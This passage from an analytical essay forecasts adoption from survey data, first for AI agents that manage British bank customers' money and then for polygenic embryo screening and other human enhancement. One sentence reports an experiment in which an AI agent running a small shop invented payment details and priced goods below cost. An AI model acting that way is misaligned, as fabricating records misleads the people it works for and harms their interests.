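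The forecast is for the first half of 2031, five years after the survey. It should be scored by a new representative survey of at least 2,000 British adults with a bank account. The new survey should ask whether, in the past 12 months, an AI tool has moved their money, or opened, switched or renewed a financial product for them, without asking them to approve that action. Standing orders, direct debits and fraud blocks don't count. If nobody runs such a survey by the end of June 2031, the forecast is void. The chance that no such service is on general sale by then is estimated separately and is probably below one in ten.

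A single best guess would be about 8%. The FCA described a service that the customer chooses to switch on, so the deliberate choices are a better comparison. But about 2% of customers already give AI ongoing access to data or accounts, so the bottom of that range looks too low. Banks may also start with an optional service and then make it the normal way to manage an account, as they did with online banking. That could raise use above 18%, though the chance of it happening by 2031 is perhaps one in five.

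### What could break the comparison

Agents are improving much faster than the technologies in the table did. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each task given to Codex would take an experienced person, and found that the share of individual users who had handed over at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents, and found that the share of downloads that went to tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months studied.

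Better agents would remove only some of the obstacles to adoption. When the FCA asked people about their main barriers to using AI for money matters, 41% chose distrust of the information it gives, which greater accuracy could reduce. A more capable agent would do little about two other barriers, distrust of what AI would do with their data (59%) and a preference for speaking to a human (42%).

Public failures could reduce the use of agents. Chain Store Age's *Survey* reports a study by the media agency Horizon Media in which purchases automated by AI led to bad experiences 40% of the time. Wheeler and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent that ran a small shop for a month invented payment details and priced goods below cost. They also cite research showing that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than humans.

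Robotaxi use in San Francisco kept growing after several well-publicised accidents, so bad publicity does not always reduce demand. A security breach in a bank's AI agent could do more damage, because it might affect thousands of customers on the same day. Losses could also surprise users who overestimate their protection. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% wrongly thought they would have a formal route to complain if they followed a general chatbot's investment advice and it went wrong.

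Law could raise or lower use. The FCA commissioned its survey for a review of AI in retail finance, and it may also write rules that change the willingness it measured. A ban on payments without approval would bring the figure for 2031 close to zero. A right to refunds might raise it, since clear rules protecting people if something went wrong were the most popular of 12 conditions that would make them more likely to use AI for money (32%).

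### Whether to rely on the attitude data

The best reason to trust the surveys is that, even when the wording changes, fewer people accept an agent as its freedom grows. Visa (2026) found that 56% of respondents would let an agent search and compare products, but fewer than 40% would let one access their payment details. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports the same reluctance about money in Europe. Even among British people who already use AI, only 28% would use the autonomous version of the FCA's services, compared with 20% overall.

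Early behaviour follows the same order, so the survey seems at least to rank these activities correctly. Of the British consumers who use AI for personal finance, 72% have it summarise or explain information, 24% upload personal documents and 14% give it ongoing access.

The strongest argument for ignoring the surveys is that respondents often won't be the ones deciding whether to adopt agents. Employers and software companies can increase use regardless of public opinion, and chatbots spread while more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Willingness may also rise with use. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase, compared with 8% of those who never used it. But people who are keen on AI start using it sooner, so this gap greatly overstates the effect of use alone.

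The surveys are therefore useful for predicting adoption when people must connect an agent to their own bank account, but of very little use when it comes built into office software or a phone. For office agents, a forecaster would learn more by asking a thousand firms what they plan to buy in the next six months.

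## Human enhancement

Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to improve healthy people rather than to treat disease. It includes drugs that sharpen concentration, brain implants that improve memory, and choosing embryos for their likely height or intelligence. Healthy adults have to decide for themselves to take a drug or have an operation, whereas a software company can switch on an AI agent for people who never asked for one. Surveys of what people want should therefore predict adoption better for enhancement than for office agents.

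### Where treatment ends

The boundary between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw, because one technology can serve both purposes. *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that could either repair a memory damaged by injury or improve a normal one beyond the usual range. Vaccines give healthy people more resistance to a disease than they would naturally have, yet most people think of them as medicine.

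Polygenic embryo screening is even harder to classify as treatment or enhancement. A couple has IVF, a laboratory reads DNA from several embryos, and a company combines the small effects of many genetic variants into a score for each disease or trait. The couple then uses the scores to choose an embryo. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, choosing the best of five embryos would cut the risk of type 2 diabetes from the average of 30% to 20%. None of the embryos is ill, so the parents are not treating anyone, but few people would call a lower risk of diabetes an enhancement.

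*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviewed 54 articles and found debate over what separates a condition from a trait and what "healthy" means. For example, a polygenic score for obesity looks medical and one for body weight looks cosmetic, although the two would rank embryos in much the same order.

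### What people have said since 1978

The table lists American survey answers about enhancement. The 1978 figure comes from the Harris survey that asked women about IVF.

| Year | Question | Share saying yes | Kind of answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Would you want to choose a baby's characteristics? | 27% of women | Willingness | Harris |
| 1986 | Do you approve of changing cells to raise the intelligence children inherit? | 44% | Approval | Office of Technology Assessment |
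| 1992 | The same | 42% | Approval | March of Dimes |
| 2014 | Would it be better if parents could alter their children's DNA to make them smarter, healthier or more athletic? | 26% | Approval | Pew Research Center |
| 2014 | Would you get a brain implant to improve your memory or mental capacity? | 26% | Willingness | Pew Research Center |

Later surveys do not show growing support for raising children's intelligence. In 2004 the Genetics and Public Policy Center, an American research group, found that 28% approved of choosing embryos for strength or intelligence. In 2018 Pew found that 19% thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes for intelligence, compared with 72% for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Every survey found less than half in favour of raising intelligence, but only the 1986 and 1992 questions match, so differences in wording may explain much of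 the variation.

Pew's 2014 question about altering children's DNA mixed treatment with enhancement, so someone who wanted healthier children but not cleverer ones had no good answer. In response, 66% said the change would be for the worse. Pew's question about brain implants was clearer. In 2014, 72% said they would not get one, compared with 66% in 2016 and 78% in a survey published in 2022. Pew described the implant differently each time, so these changes may mean little, but in every survey at least twice as many people would refuse an implant as would accept one.

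#### Embryo screening

Support looks higher when researchers ask about screening embryos. In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 American adults for the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would use a service to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Each person considered one of three services: polygenic screening of embryos, editing an embryo's genes, or a preparation course for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Respondents were to assume that the service was free. For the two genetic services, they were also to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

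| Service | No moral objection | Average chance of using it | More than 50% likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Polygenic screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |

This is the kind of question Juster recommended. If respondents estimated their own chances accurately, about 43 in every 100 people having IVF would use free screening to improve a child's education. Graduates gave higher chances than non-graduates (48% against 40%), and under-35s gave higher chances than the whole sample.

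*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) is the best survey of attitudes to screening in general. The researchers showed about 1,400 Americans an animated introduction and sample embryo reports, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. Of the rest, 72% approved of people using screening and 11% disapproved. Approval depended heavily on the purpose. Most people approved of choosing embryos by their risk of physical illness (77%) or psychiatric illness (72%), but 36% approved of choosing them for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits. Among specific traits, 37% approved of screening for intelligence and 19% for skin colour.

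Much of this approval seems shallow. In a second sample of 192 people, Furrer and colleagues showed half the respondents a list of 13 possible problems, such as false expectations and the promotion of eugenics, before asking their opinion. Approval was 43% in that group and 71% among those who saw the list afterwards. Disapproval was similar (14% and 10%), but more of the people who saw the list first were unsure. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* likewise suggests that high approval may reflect a first reaction to the general idea rather than a considered judgement.

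Attitudes also differ between countries. Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, repeated the American education questions in Singapore in October 2023. In Singapore, 58% of respondents said they were more than 50% likely to use embryo screening, compared with 38% of Americans. Singaporean law forbids the service, although most people there see no moral objection to it.

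Haining and colleagues found that Malays in Singapore, most of whom are Muslim, were especially willing to use screening, and suggested that screening may be more acceptable in Islam than gene editing because it does not alter God's creation. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* gives little support to this idea, reporting that only 20.5% of the Muslim undergraduates surveyed agreed with polygenic screening and about 55% disagreed. However, the Singaporean result rests on a small number of Malays, and the Malaysian students were judging the practice rather than saying whether they would use a free service.

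### What healthy people use

Nobody can yet compare survey answers about brain implants with adoption. Uptake among healthy people is zero because no company sells them an implant. Researchers have tried implants in patients since the 2000s, and the American company Neuralink put its first into a person in January 2024, but these devices aim to restore movement or communication. Attitudes to embryo editing can't yet be compared with adoption either. Meyer and colleagues count three children, all in China, whose genes a scientist illegally edited as embryos, and about 70 countries forbid the practice.

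Some healthy students and workers take stimulants such as Ritalin and Adderall, which are prescribed for attention disorders, to study or work for longer. In 2008 the journal Nature polled its readers online. Of about 1,400 who answered, roughly four in five thought healthy adults should be allowed to take such drugs, and one in five had taken one for a non-medical reason. These figures can't be used to calculate what share of willing people go on to use the drugs, because people can approve of them without being willing to take them, and users were probably more likely to answer the poll. Users are also hard to count, because taking the drugs without a prescription is usually illegal and some people take them to stay awake at parties or lose weight rather than to study or work. Researchers don't seem to have asked healthy people whether they would use stimulants and then checked whether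 they did.

Embryo screening is the only one of these products that healthy people can buy openly and that surveys have described fairly well. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes what three American companies sell. Orchid Health calculates only health risks. Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour, baldness and left-handedness. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (December 2026) reported that Nucleus tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

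The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born as a result. American clinics carried out about 450,000 IVF cycles in 2024. Even 1,000 customers would be only about one for every 450 cycles, so uptake among IVF patients is probably well under 1%. Dividing that by the 38% who thought they were likely to use free screening gives a conversion ratio below 0.03. NPR's count may miss customers of older companies, but it also includes people from outside the United States.

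This ratio is weak evidence of how well people predict their own choices, because most IVF patients have never had the offer that the survey described. Meyer and colleagues told respondents the service was free, but it can cost as much as $50,000. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and other professional bodies say that the scores are not ready for clinical use, so many fertility doctors are unlikely to suggest them.

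### Private demand and preferred regulation

Governments could also limit what people buy, and a person may want a technology for themselves while wanting tight rules on it. Immordino and colleagues tested whether the features that make people adopt an enhancement also shape how they want the government to regulate it. In October 2025 they surveyed 5,556 American adults whose sex, age, race, education and region roughly matched the population. Each person read one description of a technology, in which the researchers varied four features at random:

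- *Benefit*: younger-looking skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or better memory and concentration, which the survey linked to productivity at work.
- *Method*: an implant, gene editing that affects only the user, or gene editing that the user's children would inherit.
- *Purpose*: restoring a normal level or going beyond it.
- *Risk*: a 1% chance of either mild, temporary side effects or severe, long-lasting ones.

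Respondents said whether they would adopt the technology if they could get it that day. They also rated how strictly it should be regulated, from 0 (legal with no rules) to 10 (a total ban), and their ethical concern, from 0 to 10. Because each respondent read a randomly chosen description, differences in the answers show the effect of each feature.

Overall, 53% would adopt the technology they read about. The share was 58% for health, 51% for productivity and 48% for skin. The next table gives each feature's effect with the others held constant.

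| Feature | Adoption (percentage points) | Desired regulation (0–10) | Ethical concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health benefit rather than cosmetic | +10.4 | +0.16 | No clear effect |
| Productivity benefit rather than cosmetic | +5.2 | −1.05 | +0.53 |
| Inherited gene editing rather than an implant | +3.2 | +0.15 | +0.32 |
| Non-inherited gene editing rather than an implant | +4.5 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
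| Severe side effects rather than mild | −5.2 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Enhancing rather than restoring | −5.5 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

Describing the same technology as an enhancement rather than a repair put off about as many people as the prospect of severe side effects did. The true effect may be larger, because many respondents did not have the problems the repairs were meant to fix, such as memory loss after an injury, and some may have turned them down for that reason.

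The researchers then asked people who had refused a health or productivity technology whether they would adopt it for a bigger benefit, up to ten more years of healthy life or a doubled salary. About 28% of everyone asked about these technologies would not adopt at any benefit. The share was 32% for enhancement and 22% for restoration, a wider gap than between severe side effects (29%) and mild ones (26%). When explaining their answers in their own words, these refusers were more than five times as likely as adopters to mention moral limits, human nature or religion. Some refusals may have been hasty, since ticking a box takes less thought than working out an acceptable salary.

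Only 6% of all respondents, and about 13% of the firm refusers, wanted to ban the technology. The most popular choice, at 44%, was to keep it legal but tightly controlled, and another 32% wanted moderate rules.

Immordino and colleagues conclude that private demand is an unreliable guide to the regulation people want. Their results support this, although three features move adoption and desired regulation in opposite directions, as one would expect if people want fewer rules on things they like. Severe side effects and an enhancing purpose make people less likely to adopt and more in favor of regulation, while a productivity benefit does the reverse. Health benefits and inherited gene editing, however, raise both adoption and the desire for rules. A productivity benefit also changes adoption about as much as severe side effects do, but changes desired regulation nearly five times as much.

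Productivity technologies caused the most ethical concern but attracted the weakest demand for rules. Answers to other questions suggest why. People worried that it would be unfair if only those who could pay benefited, and they were more willing to subsidise productivity technologies, and less willing to tax them, than cosmetic ones. Someone with that worry may want wider access rather than stricter rules. A forecaster who treated concern as a sign of coming restrictions would therefore expect the most restrictions on the technologies people least wanted to regulate.

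### A forecast for embryo screening

The forecast below is for American births in 2036 and covers screening of two or more embryos for diseases or traits influenced by many genes, where the parents receive the scores before choosing an embryo. Researchers could check the forecast against a survey of IVF patients or clinics' records. If neither exists by the end of 2038, the forecast is void. The chance that the United States will have banned this screening by 2036 is a separate estimate, probably below one in ten because so few people want a ban.

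#### People already having IVF

In the survey by Furrer and colleagues, 82% were at least slightly interested in screening if they were already having IVF. Slight interest doesn't commit anyone to buying, so that figure is a poor starting point for predicting use. Among those interested, the median amount they would pay for screening if someone else covered the IVF was $1,000, and the published spread of answers implies that a quarter would pay at least $2,600 to $3,600. A quarter of 82% is about 20%, so if screening cost about $3,000, roughly 20 IVF patients in 100 would say they would buy it. If it were free, the figure from Meyer and colleagues suggests that about 38 in 100 would be likely to use it, even for education alone.

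The right conversion ratio depends on who offers the test. If patients have to find a company and pay for it, the Huntington's test is a reasonable comparison, with a ratio of 0.26. If clinics offer it during treatment, breast cancer gene tests are closer, with a ratio of 0.89. Applying these ratios gives 5 to 34 users per 100 IVF patients. The true figures should be lower, because some patients produce only one usable embryo and have no choice to make.

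#### People who would have IVF for the screening

Furrer and colleagues also asked whether people would consider IVF specifically for screening. About 30% said probably or definitely, 25% said they might or might not, and 45% said probably or definitely not. The United States has about 3.5 million births a year without IVF, so taken literally, the 30% would mean more than a million extra families using IVF each year.

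Very few families have had IVF only for screening. Even if 500 did so in a single year, which is almost certainly too many given how few customers the companies report, the conversion ratio would be about 0.0005, close to the ratio for cryonics. IVF patients are a poor guide to what fertile couples will do, because fertile couples can have a child without paying for IVF, injecting hormones or undergoing an operation to collect eggs.

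People with much stronger reasons to use embryo testing also hesitate. *Reproductive Decision‐Making Among BRCA1/2 Pathogenic Variants Carriers and Physicians* reports that 73% of 89 participants would have used it or would consider it to avoid passing on a mutation. But 71% worried about the hormones, including most of those who wanted the test. Another survey, *Attitudes toward genetic testing, family planning and preimplantation genetic testing*, covers people with a mutation in CDKN2A, which raises the risk of melanoma, an often deadly skin cancer. Only 19% of confirmed carriers would consider embryo testing, and 47% would not. Since so few of these carriers would consider it, the public's 30% probably reflects mostly curiosity rather than intent to use it.

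#### The range

The table shows calculations for two outcomes. In one, disapproval holds, professional bodies keep advising against the scores, and patients pay for them privately. In the other, disapproval fades and clinics offer screening free or at a low price. Both calculations assume that births and IVF births stay at their 2024 levels and that screened patients are as likely as others to have a baby.

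| | Disapproval holds | Disapproval fades |
|---|---|---|
| IVF patients who say they would use it, per 100 | 20 | 38 |
| Conversion ratio | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| IVF patients who use it, per 100 | 5 | 34 |
| Screened babies from these patients | 5,000 | 34,000 |
| Other families who say they would consider IVF for it | 1.06 million | 1.06 million |
| Conversion ratio | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Screened babies from these families | 500 | 11,000 |
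| Share of all American births | 0.15% | 1.2% |

The 0.01 ratio is a guess, about 20 times the present one. A ratio of 0.1 would add about 100,000 babies a year and double IVF births, which American clinics would struggle to handle within ten years. If the share of births from IVF doubled for other reasons, as it nearly did between 2013 and 2024, the figure in the last column would rise to about 2.2%.

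The lower outcome looks more likely for 2036, with perhaps 10% of IVF patients using screening. Some clinics will probably offer it before the professional bodies change their advice, and prices should fall as companies compete.

### Whether disapproval will hold

Writers who expect attitudes to soften usually cite IVF, as Meyer and colleagues do, but that comparison relies on polls from 1969 and 1978 that used different questions.

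The benefits of IVF were also easier to see than those of embryo screening. When an infertile couple had a healthy baby, people could see that IVF had worked, but a healthy child chosen from five embryos doesn't show that screening worked, since most unscreened children are healthy too. Parents can't know whether the child they chose is cleverer than the others would have been, and companies will wait decades to learn whether selecting embryos by their scores reduced heart disease. Familiarity may therefore increase acceptance of screening less than it did for IVF.

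Approval of raising children's intelligence has also been stable. It was 44% in 1986 and is still below half, after four decades in which IVF, genetic testing and gene therapy all became real. Many of the people who firmly refused in the 2025 experiment gave moral reasons, which a better product would not address.

The case that attitudes will soften is stronger for disease screening. Only 11% of people now disapprove of screening in general, less than half the share who opposed IVF in 1978, so little opposition remains to fade. Trait selection could then spread through medical use. One client told NPR that he signed up mainly to avoid passing on type 1 diabetes, but was intrigued that he could also see the embryos' likely hair and eye colours. Once a laboratory has read an embryo's DNA, adding a score for height or IQ costs little, and parents who would never have paid for the score on its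 own may look at it.

Seeing other people use screening might persuade some refusers, but the one direct test found a small effect. Meyer and colleagues told half of their respondents that 90% of people having babies used the service and the other half that 10% did. The group that heard 90% put their chance of using screening only five points higher on average.

Even if everyone accepted embryo screening, most parents would not use it. More than four in five Americans now consider IVF morally acceptable, yet about 3% of births involve it, because most couples don't need it and few would choose it for its own sake. An easier way to make embryos would change the forecast more than any shift in opinion. Researchers are trying to grow eggs from stem cells, which could spare women the hormones and the operation. If that worked safely, the 30% who say they would consider IVF for the screening would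 be considering a much easier procedure, and the ratio from cryonics would no longer be a sensible guide.
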